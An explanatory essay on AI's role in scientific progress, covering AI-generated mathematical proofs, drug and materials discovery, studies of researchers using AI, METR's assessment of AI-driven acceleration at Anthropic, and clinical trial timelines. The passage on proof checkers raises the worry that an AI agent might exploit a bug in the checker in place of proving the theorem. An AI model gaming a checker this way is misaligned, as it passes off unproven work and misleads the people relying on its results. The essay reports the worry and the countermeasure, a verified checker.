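On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a 100 × 100 table in roughly a million steps, but the best known methods for the permanent need around 2^100, a 31-digit number.

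The new proofs show that no scheme of additions and multiplications can make the permanent comparably easy. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which is faster than any fixed power of the table's size n but much slower than 2^n. Both proofs have Lean versions.

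Aaronson also describes a result in which people did more of the work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They write that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they then verified, simplified and clarified them.

In October the company Axiom Math finished checking the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are of whole numbers. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills around 15,000 pages and shows that the list of these groups is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

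The AI agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments for the classification of finite simple groups, and the most serious required proving one of the main theorems in a different way. People still played a large part, since *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors.

Such work has sped up quickly. Fifteen people once spent six years putting one part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into a form that a computer could check. In 2026, a team led from Tsinghua University used AI to do the same for that theorem and three others in about seven months, according to China Science Daily (2026). A member of the team said in that report, published on 3 September, that the complete classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom released it less than eight weeks later.

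Few of these results will make anything cheaper soon. For example, OpenAI's release includes a faster way to multiply very large whole numbers, but based on the running time Aaronson quotes, it would save less than a billionth of the work even for numbers with a billion digits. AI has also made more modest discoveries that were useful immediately. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The new method freed about 0.7% of the company's computing power.

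### Why proof checkers make a field fast

Experts can take months or years to check a long proof by hand, and they have to check it again if the author fixes a mistake. The proof checker Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, no matter who wrote the proof or how strange it looks. An AI system can therefore make thousands of bad guesses, throw them away and keep the one that works.

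A checker also makes it easier to divide the work. If one agent proves a small result, dozens of others can use it immediately without trusting the first agent or reading its argument. Companies can also use a checker to train models, by having them attempt many problems and rewarding only the proofs that pass. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, argues that such methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself.

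Checkers can have bugs too. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding them, and some mathematicians worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to, but wrote a new checker anyway (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The new checker comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false result, and it was one of the programs that approved the Riemann proof.

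The proof checker Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the code states what its author meant. More importantly for the last invention argument, no program can determine within half an hour whether a new drug is safe, so biologists have to test it in cells, animals and patients.

### Biology and chemistry

The earlier landmark in biology is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but working out a single shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 the company entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of an experiment. By 2022 the company had published predictions for around 200 million proteins.

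The contest was a quick and reliable test because the answers already existed, which isn't the case for a protein that nobody has ever made. In January 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and its partners reported using AI to design proteins that block snake venom toxins. The researchers chose the toxins, made the most promising designs and tested them in mice. Between 80% and 100% of the treated mice survived an otherwise lethal dose, depending on the toxin and the treatment. A computer can generate designs like these in hours, but making the proteins and testing them in animals takes much longer.

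Clark cited viruses designed from scratch as a sign that AI can do frontier science. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported that AI models trained on DNA had written complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. "From scratch" slightly overstates this, because the researchers used a well-studied virus as a template and trained the models further on its relatives. They made about 300 of the genomes and put them into bacteria, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the template virus.

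Many molecules that look promising in computer searches are hard to make. In August 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using AI to search more than 36 million possible compounds for antibiotics. In one search, against the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, the team asked chemical suppliers about 80 of the best candidates. The suppliers could make only two, one of which worked very well. A second search, against a bacterium that causes skin infections, led to 22 more compounds, of which six worked. The best compound from each search also treated infections in mice. Other drugs designed largely by AI had already entered human trials, which take years.

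AI agents can also suggest an explanation, choose an experiment and interpret the results. In May 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported on Robin, a system that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested that a treatment could help cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It proposed drugs, which people tested on cells in a dish. Robin then analysed the results and proposed another round.

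The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used to treat glaucoma. The project took only about two and a half months from the first idea to the paper, but the promising result was in cells, and nobody knew whether the drug would save patients' sight.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a hypothesis is new. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had reached the same answer after about a decade of work but had not yet published it. However, the system could read the group's earlier papers, which contained parts of the answer. The group's decade of work also included experiments, which the system did not run.

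### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Self-driving laboratories are designed to shorten the wait for experiments. Software chooses each test, robots run it, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported such an experiment on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery taken out of living cells. Researchers use it to make small amounts of protein quickly, but the ingredients are expensive.

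People set the goal of making a particular protein more cheaply. They chose one that glows green, so a machine could measure how much each mixture had produced from the light it gave off. Each round then went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, varying the ingredients and their amounts.
2. A program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out.
3. Ginkgo's robots prepared the mixtures on plastic plates with hundreds of small wells, let the reactions run and measured the glow.
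4. GPT-5 analysed the measurements, formed explanations for them and designed the next batch.

Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cost of a gram of protein fell about 40%, from the previous best of $698 to $422. Once GPT-5 had access to a web browser and relevant papers, it took three rounds and about two months to beat the earlier record. People still had to handle the ingredients and improve some of the procedures.

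This is good evidence that a general-purpose AI model can run a long series of real experiments. But the conditions were unusually favourable because the reactions took only hours, a machine could read the results, and there was only one number to improve. The researchers showed the gain for only one protein.

Better equipment can sometimes shorten each round of experiments. In July 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University described a self-driving laboratory in which chemicals flow continuously through thin tubes. Sensors measure the reaction every half second, so the software no longer has to wait for each reaction to finish. The lab collected at least ten times as much data as the group's earlier method did in the same time. This supports Amodei's view that researchers can get around some slow experiments, although the technique works only for reactions that can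 run in a tube.

### How many of the new materials are new?

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable. A crystal counts as stable if calculations indicate that it would not break down into other compounds, whether or not anyone knows how to make it or has a use for it. Other researchers had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently, good evidence that at least some of the predictions were right.

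The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which would make them impractical for almost any use.

A related dispute concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. AI suggests the recipes and interprets the X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder's group reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalyzed the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken a known compound with randomly arranged atoms for a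 new one with an orderly arrangement.

Ceder's group replied that it had aimed to show what a laboratory could do by itself, and acknowledged that a person could interpret the patterns more carefully. The robots did run for 17 days and make dozens of substances, so the dispute is mostly about identifying what they had made, a problem that faster robots would not fix.

It can be difficult to check whether even a single material is new. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that MatterGen, a system that designs materials with requested properties, had proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, which a partner laboratory made. The compound's measured stiffness was within about 20% of the target. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that researchers had already described the same compound in 1972, and that it was in MatterGen's training data.

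### Energy technology

Cheap energy is central to Hassabis's and Altman's hopes, but AI has made less progress toward usable results there than toward proofs in mathematics. In January 2024 Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described a search for a battery material that would need less lithium. AI models and physics calculations narrowed about 32 million candidates to 18, and laboratory staff chose one, made it and put it into a working test battery. The material could use up to 70% less lithium than some existing ones.

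The large-scale computer screening took about 80 hours of a project that lasted almost nine months, so infinitely fast computers would have shortened the project by only about 1%. AI's main contribution was to spare researchers years of testing unsuitable materials.

AI has also helped with fusion, which could produce energy by joining light atoms in an extremely hot gas called a plasma. Powerful magnets have to hold the plasma in place. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI system in a simulator, then let it control the magnets of a real reactor. It held the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a Princeton-led team reported a system that predicted a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the reactor to avoid it.

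Such a system can react much faster than a human operator, and a commercial reactor might well need one. But neither experiment produced more energy than it consumed. Designers also need materials that can survive for years beside the plasma, and although researchers can practise controlling a plasma in a simulator, they can't use one to prove that a reactor wall will last.

### Solving problems and understanding them

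On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The group, which includes Terence Tao, accepts that AI can solve major problems but objects to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want solutions mainly for the understanding that comes with them. Solving a hard problem used to be a good sign that someone had understood something new, but it is a much weaker sign if a machine can produce the solution without the understanding.

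The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared two months later and illustrates their worry. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A mathematician who read 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal, perhaps very soon, and Khanna, Putterman and Song's work shows that people can do this for at least some AI results.

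How much it matters for abundance that people understand a discovery depends on the field. Doctors prescribed aspirin to relieve headaches for more than 70 years before anyone explained how it works. But understanding helps people see where else an idea might be useful and notice mistakes when no program can check the answer. The A-Lab dispute began because chemists who understood the X-ray patterns didn't believe the software's analysis of them.

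Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer, who study complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argue that scientists would still have plenty to do even if machines solved every useful problem. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they imagine aliens arriving with all the knowledge scientists hope to discover. People would have to learn to communicate with the aliens and then work out what they knew, which might take generations. Kempes and Krakauer also point out that more people play chess now than before computers became unbeatable, and that top players use the computers as coaches.

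Their examples are convincing about why people might keep doing science, but they don't count against the last invention argument, because Good said only that people would no longer need to invent. Another of their examples is the quartz watch, which nearly destroyed the Swiss watch industry. Swiss firms survived by making beautiful mechanical watches for people who admire the skill, while anyone who just wanted to know the time could buy a cheap, more accurate quartz watch.

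### Why successes don't give a rate of progress

Published discoveries show that AI can do certain things, but not how much faster it makes science, mainly because researchers rarely publish their failures. OpenAI gave more information than most. It tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. If the failed attempts also used three hours of computing each, the model used about 32 hours per success, which is still very little for a problem that experts had failed to solve.

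The first wave of results also comes from a backlog. Suppose a new system solves in one month all the problems within its reach that had built up over 50 years. Fifty years is 600 months, so this is a 600-fold speed-up, but the following month the system might find very few problems left that it could solve. Better models will reach harder problems and mathematicians will keep posing new ones, so the pace need not collapse, but the first month's results are not enough to predict it.

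AI may also have sped up some discoveries much less than others. Experts were already making progress on the Unique Games conjecture. When rumours of OpenAI's proof spread in September, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, might have stayed open for decades without AI.

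A list of problems chosen before these AI systems existed gives a fairer test, because nobody could have picked them to suit AI. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven unsolved problems. People had solved one by the summer of 2026. AI systems then helped solve at least two more, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about fluid flow, in less than three months. Seven problems are too few to give a precise rate, but together with the hundreds of other results, these solutions make it very likely that mathematics has sped up enormously.

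Nothing comparable has happened in biology. Amodei's prediction requires about ten discoveries a year as important as CRISPR. AlphaFold is probably that important, but the new antibiotics, the viruses and the cheaper green protein aren't yet. To measure the speed-up in a laboratory science, researchers would have to record failures as well as successes, and compare scientists who had AI with similar scientists who didn't.

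## Studies of researchers who work with AI

A randomised trial is the fairest way to compare scientists with and without AI, because chance decides who gets to use it and the two groups should otherwise be alike on average. Few teams have run such trials on research itself, and most of the trials used small samples and outdated AI models. Studies that count published papers cover millions of scientists, but those scientists choose for themselves whether to use AI.

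### Ideas that looked better on paper

In 2024 three computer scientists at Stanford had experts rate research ideas about language models without telling them who wrote each one. The experts rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than those of human researchers. The team then tested whether the ideas worked, in a study reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea, either from a human expert or from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

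These are the average scores out of ten, before and after the work:

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance. The experts had clearly overrated the AI ideas, but it is less clear that the human ideas were better. The people who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours on average, against 113 for the human ideas), although reviewers thought both groups had carried out their ideas equally faithfully.

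In most cases, an idea's first score was a poor predictor of how well it would turn out, so millions of virtual researchers would still need to test their ideas. A model can write a thousand ideas in an afternoon, but if each takes 100 hours to test, testing them all would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. AI agents can now run many software experiments themselves, which would make testing faster in computer science.

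AI reviewers could also shorten the queue if they were good at spotting the best ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus too much on technical correctness and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

### Trials in programming and laboratory work

Much of modern research consists of writing code, so trials with programmers are relevant too. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

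Cui, Demirer and colleagues found a benefit for other programmers when they combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Developers who had an AI tool that suggests code completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about ten percentage points, and the tool was much simpler than today's agents.

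METR (2026) has since collected new data on developers. Those who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error still included no effect. The trial had become hard to run because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger, but a randomised trial can't measure it if developers won't work without AI.

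Using AI can also reduce how much people learn. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a trial for Anthropic in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. This loss of learning would matter much more if people still had to check AI's work than if AI soon did all the research.

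Trials in real laboratories are rarer. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the other group completed the core tasks, so AI made no measurable difference. The AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. For example, 69% grew cells, compared with 55% without AI, but even that gap could have been chance. Professional biologists might benefit more, because they already have the manual skills and could use AI for the thinking.

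### The materials study that MIT disowned

For six months, economists seemed to have much stronger evidence from industry. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a paper about 1,018 scientists at a large American company. According to the paper, the company gave an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen teams at different times. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company made 17% more product prototypes using the new materials. The best scientists reportedly nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

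This large randomised comparison of professional scientists followed their work from discovery to product, which was almost exactly the evidence the debate lacked. Newspapers reported on it, other researchers cited it widely, and the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist asked Acemoglu and Autor how the technology worked and how the company could have got such results. They could not resolve these doubts and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review. In May the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion. It gave no details, citing student privacy laws, and said the author had left.

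The 44% figure is therefore worthless as evidence, and so is the paper's other well-known finding, that AI helps the best scientists most. Either could still be true. AI does speed up the search for candidate materials, as GNoME's millions of predictions show, but no comparable trial has shown that industrial scientists discover and patent far more with it.

### More papers on fewer topics

The largest study of publications, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), examined 41 million papers in the natural sciences. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI, which included older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the study's two main results: scientists who used AI published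 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics was 4.63% narrower.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point on a kind of map, with papers on similar subjects close together, and comparing how far the points spread. The range probably narrows because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so scientists who use it gather around the same well-studied problems. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

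AI doesn't always draw research toward areas that already have plenty of data. It can also supply data where there was little, as AlphaFold 2 did by predicting the shapes of proteins. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who found that after its release, basic research increased on proteins whose shapes nobody had worked out before, relative to proteins whose shapes biologists already knew.

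Theory doesn't settle which effect will be stronger. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, moderately good AI leads scientists to fill small gaps in existing knowledge, and only very capable AI leads them to explore further from what is known. Bazzichi and colleagues get nearly the opposite result for companies under some conditions. In their model, AI at first encourages companies to combine distant ideas, but once it does enough of the research, rivals overtake each invention so quickly that risky projects are no longer profitable.

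Most of the threefold difference in papers is due to selection effects rather than AI. Scientists who adopt AI may have larger teams and more money, or work in fields where people publish more anyway. Suppose 20 scientists out of 100 publish six papers a year each and the other 80 publish one. If half of the productive group but only a tenth of the others adopt AI, adopters will publish about 2.3 times as many papers on average as non-adopters, even if AI has no effect.

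Following the same scientists over time removes part of this problem. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, using about two million papers posted online before formal publication. They looked for signs of AI-written text in the papers' summaries. After a scientist first seemed to use a language model, output rose by about 36% on a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and by 50% to 60% on sites for biology and the social sciences. Some bias probably remains, because people may turn to AI when they have many results to write up, and someone who posts ten papers has ten chances to be flagged as an AI user.

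Even a real increase in papers does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Language models make writing easier, so a scientist can publish the same results sooner or divide them among more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing had become a misleading sign of quality. Papers with more complex language were more likely to end up in a journal if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it.

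At worst, extra papers slow science down. Researchers at the University of Surrey counted papers that used a large American health survey to link a disease to a single factor, such as one vitamin. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The researchers suspected that many authors had used AI to produce the papers from a formula. They also rechecked the papers on depression, and many of the links were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of links people could have tested. Other scientists have to spend time reviewing and reading such papers, or learn to ignore them.

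### Inside Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research anywhere, it should be at the companies that develop it, because their staff can use models that nobody else has and most of their experiments run on computers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team spent eleven weeks from August to October examining whether AI had sped up research at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on unreleased models. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

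Well-specified tasks are those that a program or another AI model can mark. The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look too large.

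METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would be about 1.2 without AI. The team thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The 80% figure is METR's judgement, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. METR could say that it had used such evidence but couldn't describe it. There are still good reasons to take METR's judgement seriously. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, and it criticised Anthropic openly. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk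 report in August had understated the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this estimate of AI's contribution is too high. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the company's acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have bought more of it. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If only labour changed, AI would have to make it about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. If computing power for experiments also doubled, doubling labour productivity would be enough. He estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is then less than half. One could reply that some of the effect of the extra computing should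 also be attributed to AI, if the company bought it only because AI had made it more useful.

There is even less agreement about how much faster each researcher works. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its old pace, because computing power also limits progress and ideas get harder to find. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

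Such reports deserve caution because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

The amount of code people write is a more objective measure, but it can also mislead. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold rise in code at Anthropic had increased researchers' productivity, assuming they had previously spent half their time coding. A standard model gives an increase to about 2.8 times the earlier level (8^0.5), and other versions give between 2.3 and 2.9. Kwa adds that the real figure could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same job, or higher if it also helps with the rest of the work. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

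If the staff are right, a twelvefold speed-up for individuals has only doubled the pace of progress. Benjamin Jones and others who study bottlenecks would predict this kind of gap, and it appears even in a field where experiments are unusually quick. But the gap could narrow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The doubling itself surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

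### From one researcher to a whole field

Apart from METR's first programming trial and the trial with laboratory beginners, most of the evidence suggests that researchers each produce more code or papers with AI. Nobody has measured whether a whole scientific field advances faster as a result. METR came closest, but it studied one company and measured progress by test scores.

Individual scientists' gains don't add up to the gain for science as a whole, because scientists compete. Suppose two laboratories are working on the same problem and each would normally publish three papers a year. One starts to use AI and solves the problem two months before the other, which drops the project. The first laboratory then publishes four papers that year and the second publishes two. A study comparing them would find that AI users publish twice as many papers, but the total is still six, and the field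 has one problem solved two months sooner.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. AI has helped most with design, so testing, where it has helped less, can still hold a field back.

Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold suggests a better method, because they compared proteins rather than people. If one laboratory takes a project from another, the amount of research on that protein doesn't change, so their competition doesn't distort the result. Researchers could use the same method to test whether biologists now understand those proteins sooner or find more drugs that act on them. That would take years of follow-up, since a drug whose development began when AlphaFold's predictions came out in 2021 could easily still be in trials.

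## How long discoveries take to reach use

A new drug usually spends longer in human trials than in the laboratory where researchers found it. In phase 1, doctors give it to a small number of people, mainly to check that it is safe. In phase 2 they look for signs that it works, usually in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator then decides whether the company may sell it.

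The times in this table are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The success rates come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) and cover 10,954 drug programmes between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Average time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 55.0% |
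| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91.8% |
| All stages | 10.5 years | 6.7% |

About one in fifteen drugs that enter phase 1 trials reaches the market, compared with about one in ten in a 2014 analysis. Chancellor suggests that companies may have developed the easier drugs first, and adds that they now give up on weak candidates sooner.

### If discovery took no time

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that finding a drug and testing it in animals takes about five and a half years. Adding the average time for trials and review gives 16 years in total, which allows a rough comparison of what different speed-ups would achieve:

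| Case | Discovery and animal tests | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5.5 years | 10.5 years | 16 years | None |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 1.5 times |
| Trials and review twice as fast | 5.5 years | 5.25 years | 10.75 years | 1.5 times |
| Instant discovery and one year of trials | 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 16 times |

Making discovery instant would cut the time a drug takes to reach patients by about a third, only slightly more than running trials and reviews twice as fast. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade and found a drug on the first day, the average patient would not get it until six months after the decade ended.

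A long wait doesn't by itself limit how many drugs arrive each year. If AI found ten times as many good drugs, and hospitals could test them all, ten times as many would eventually reach patients every year. The century of medical progress would start about a decade late. That progress would take longer if researchers needed one drug's test results before they could design the next.

Testing them all would be hard, though. Suppose AI became so good that every drug entering phase 1 worked. The same number of candidates would then produce about 15 times as many approved drugs, but they would need 7.5 times as many phase 3 trials, because none would drop out earlier. If companies could run no more phase 3 trials than they do now, approvals would only double.

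Clinical trials have recently become slower. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the average time for clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, and the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. Some of the delay comes from the long gaps companies often leave between trials while they make decisions and find money and staff. AI could help them plan ahead.

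### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei accepts that clinical trials involve too much bureaucracy, but he thinks they are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so doctors need a very large study to tell whether it does more good than harm.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. Suppose 2% of patients with weak bones break one each year. To have a good chance of detecting a drug that prevents 30% of these fractures, a one-year trial needs roughly 7,300 people in each group. For a drug that prevents 95% of them, it needs only about 450. (Both figures assume the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.)

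Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators authorised after about nine months of trials. He thinks two months should have been enough. He argues that medicine could still change radically within a decade if a typical drug took about a year and most trials ran side by side.

The COVID-19 vaccine trials show how fast medicine can move, but they had unusual advantages. Governments paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the companies started later phases before finishing earlier ones. The virus was also spreading quickly, so cases built up sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, but the companies still enrolled more than 43,000 people because only a small share would catch COVID-19 during the trial. Of the volunteers they counted, 170 caught it during the main part of the trial. If the disease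 had been ten times rarer, the same trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long.

Promising drugs move through development faster than others in ordinary times, but not nearly as fast as those vaccines did. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which regulators can grant on early evidence of benefit, tend to finish development about three years sooner. Drugs that the American regulator labels a "breakthrough" tend to finish about 1.3 years sooner.

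Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that a trial's chance of success is separate from how long it takes. Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it in rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do after menopause. About 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. But each one still typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. A trial can cost up to a billion dollars, and only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

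A trial of a nearly perfect osteoporosis drug would need far fewer patients, so this example doesn't refute Amodei's argument, but safety testing is a bigger problem for it. If 450 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular serious side effect, that side effect could still affect as many as one patient in 150. Ruling out rarer harms takes more people, however well the drug works, and a trial has to run for two years to find harms that take that long to appear.

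Doctors can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as bone density instead of fractures. AI could help find more of these "surrogate endpoints", but researchers would still have to convince regulators that they predict what happens to patients. Teslo reports that the effort to establish bone density as a surrogate endpoint took 12 years. Fragmented data and an opaque approval process caused much of the delay.

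Amodei also hopes that better cell models and simulations will reduce the number of human trials. Teslo replies that AI would need much more data from people to make such predictions reliable, and that this data comes from trials. She therefore wants to make small early trials easier to start. In Australia, most of them can begin once an ethics committee approves, without separate regulatory permission, and people in the industry told her that this is about twice as fast as in the United States. For later trials, Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) sensibly proposes that regulators require a randomised human trial when nothing else can settle the uncertainty.

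### Waiting for cancers to appear

Some evidence takes years to collect even when the AI works in seconds. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared AI-supported breast cancer screening with the usual method, in which two radiologists read each image. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms.

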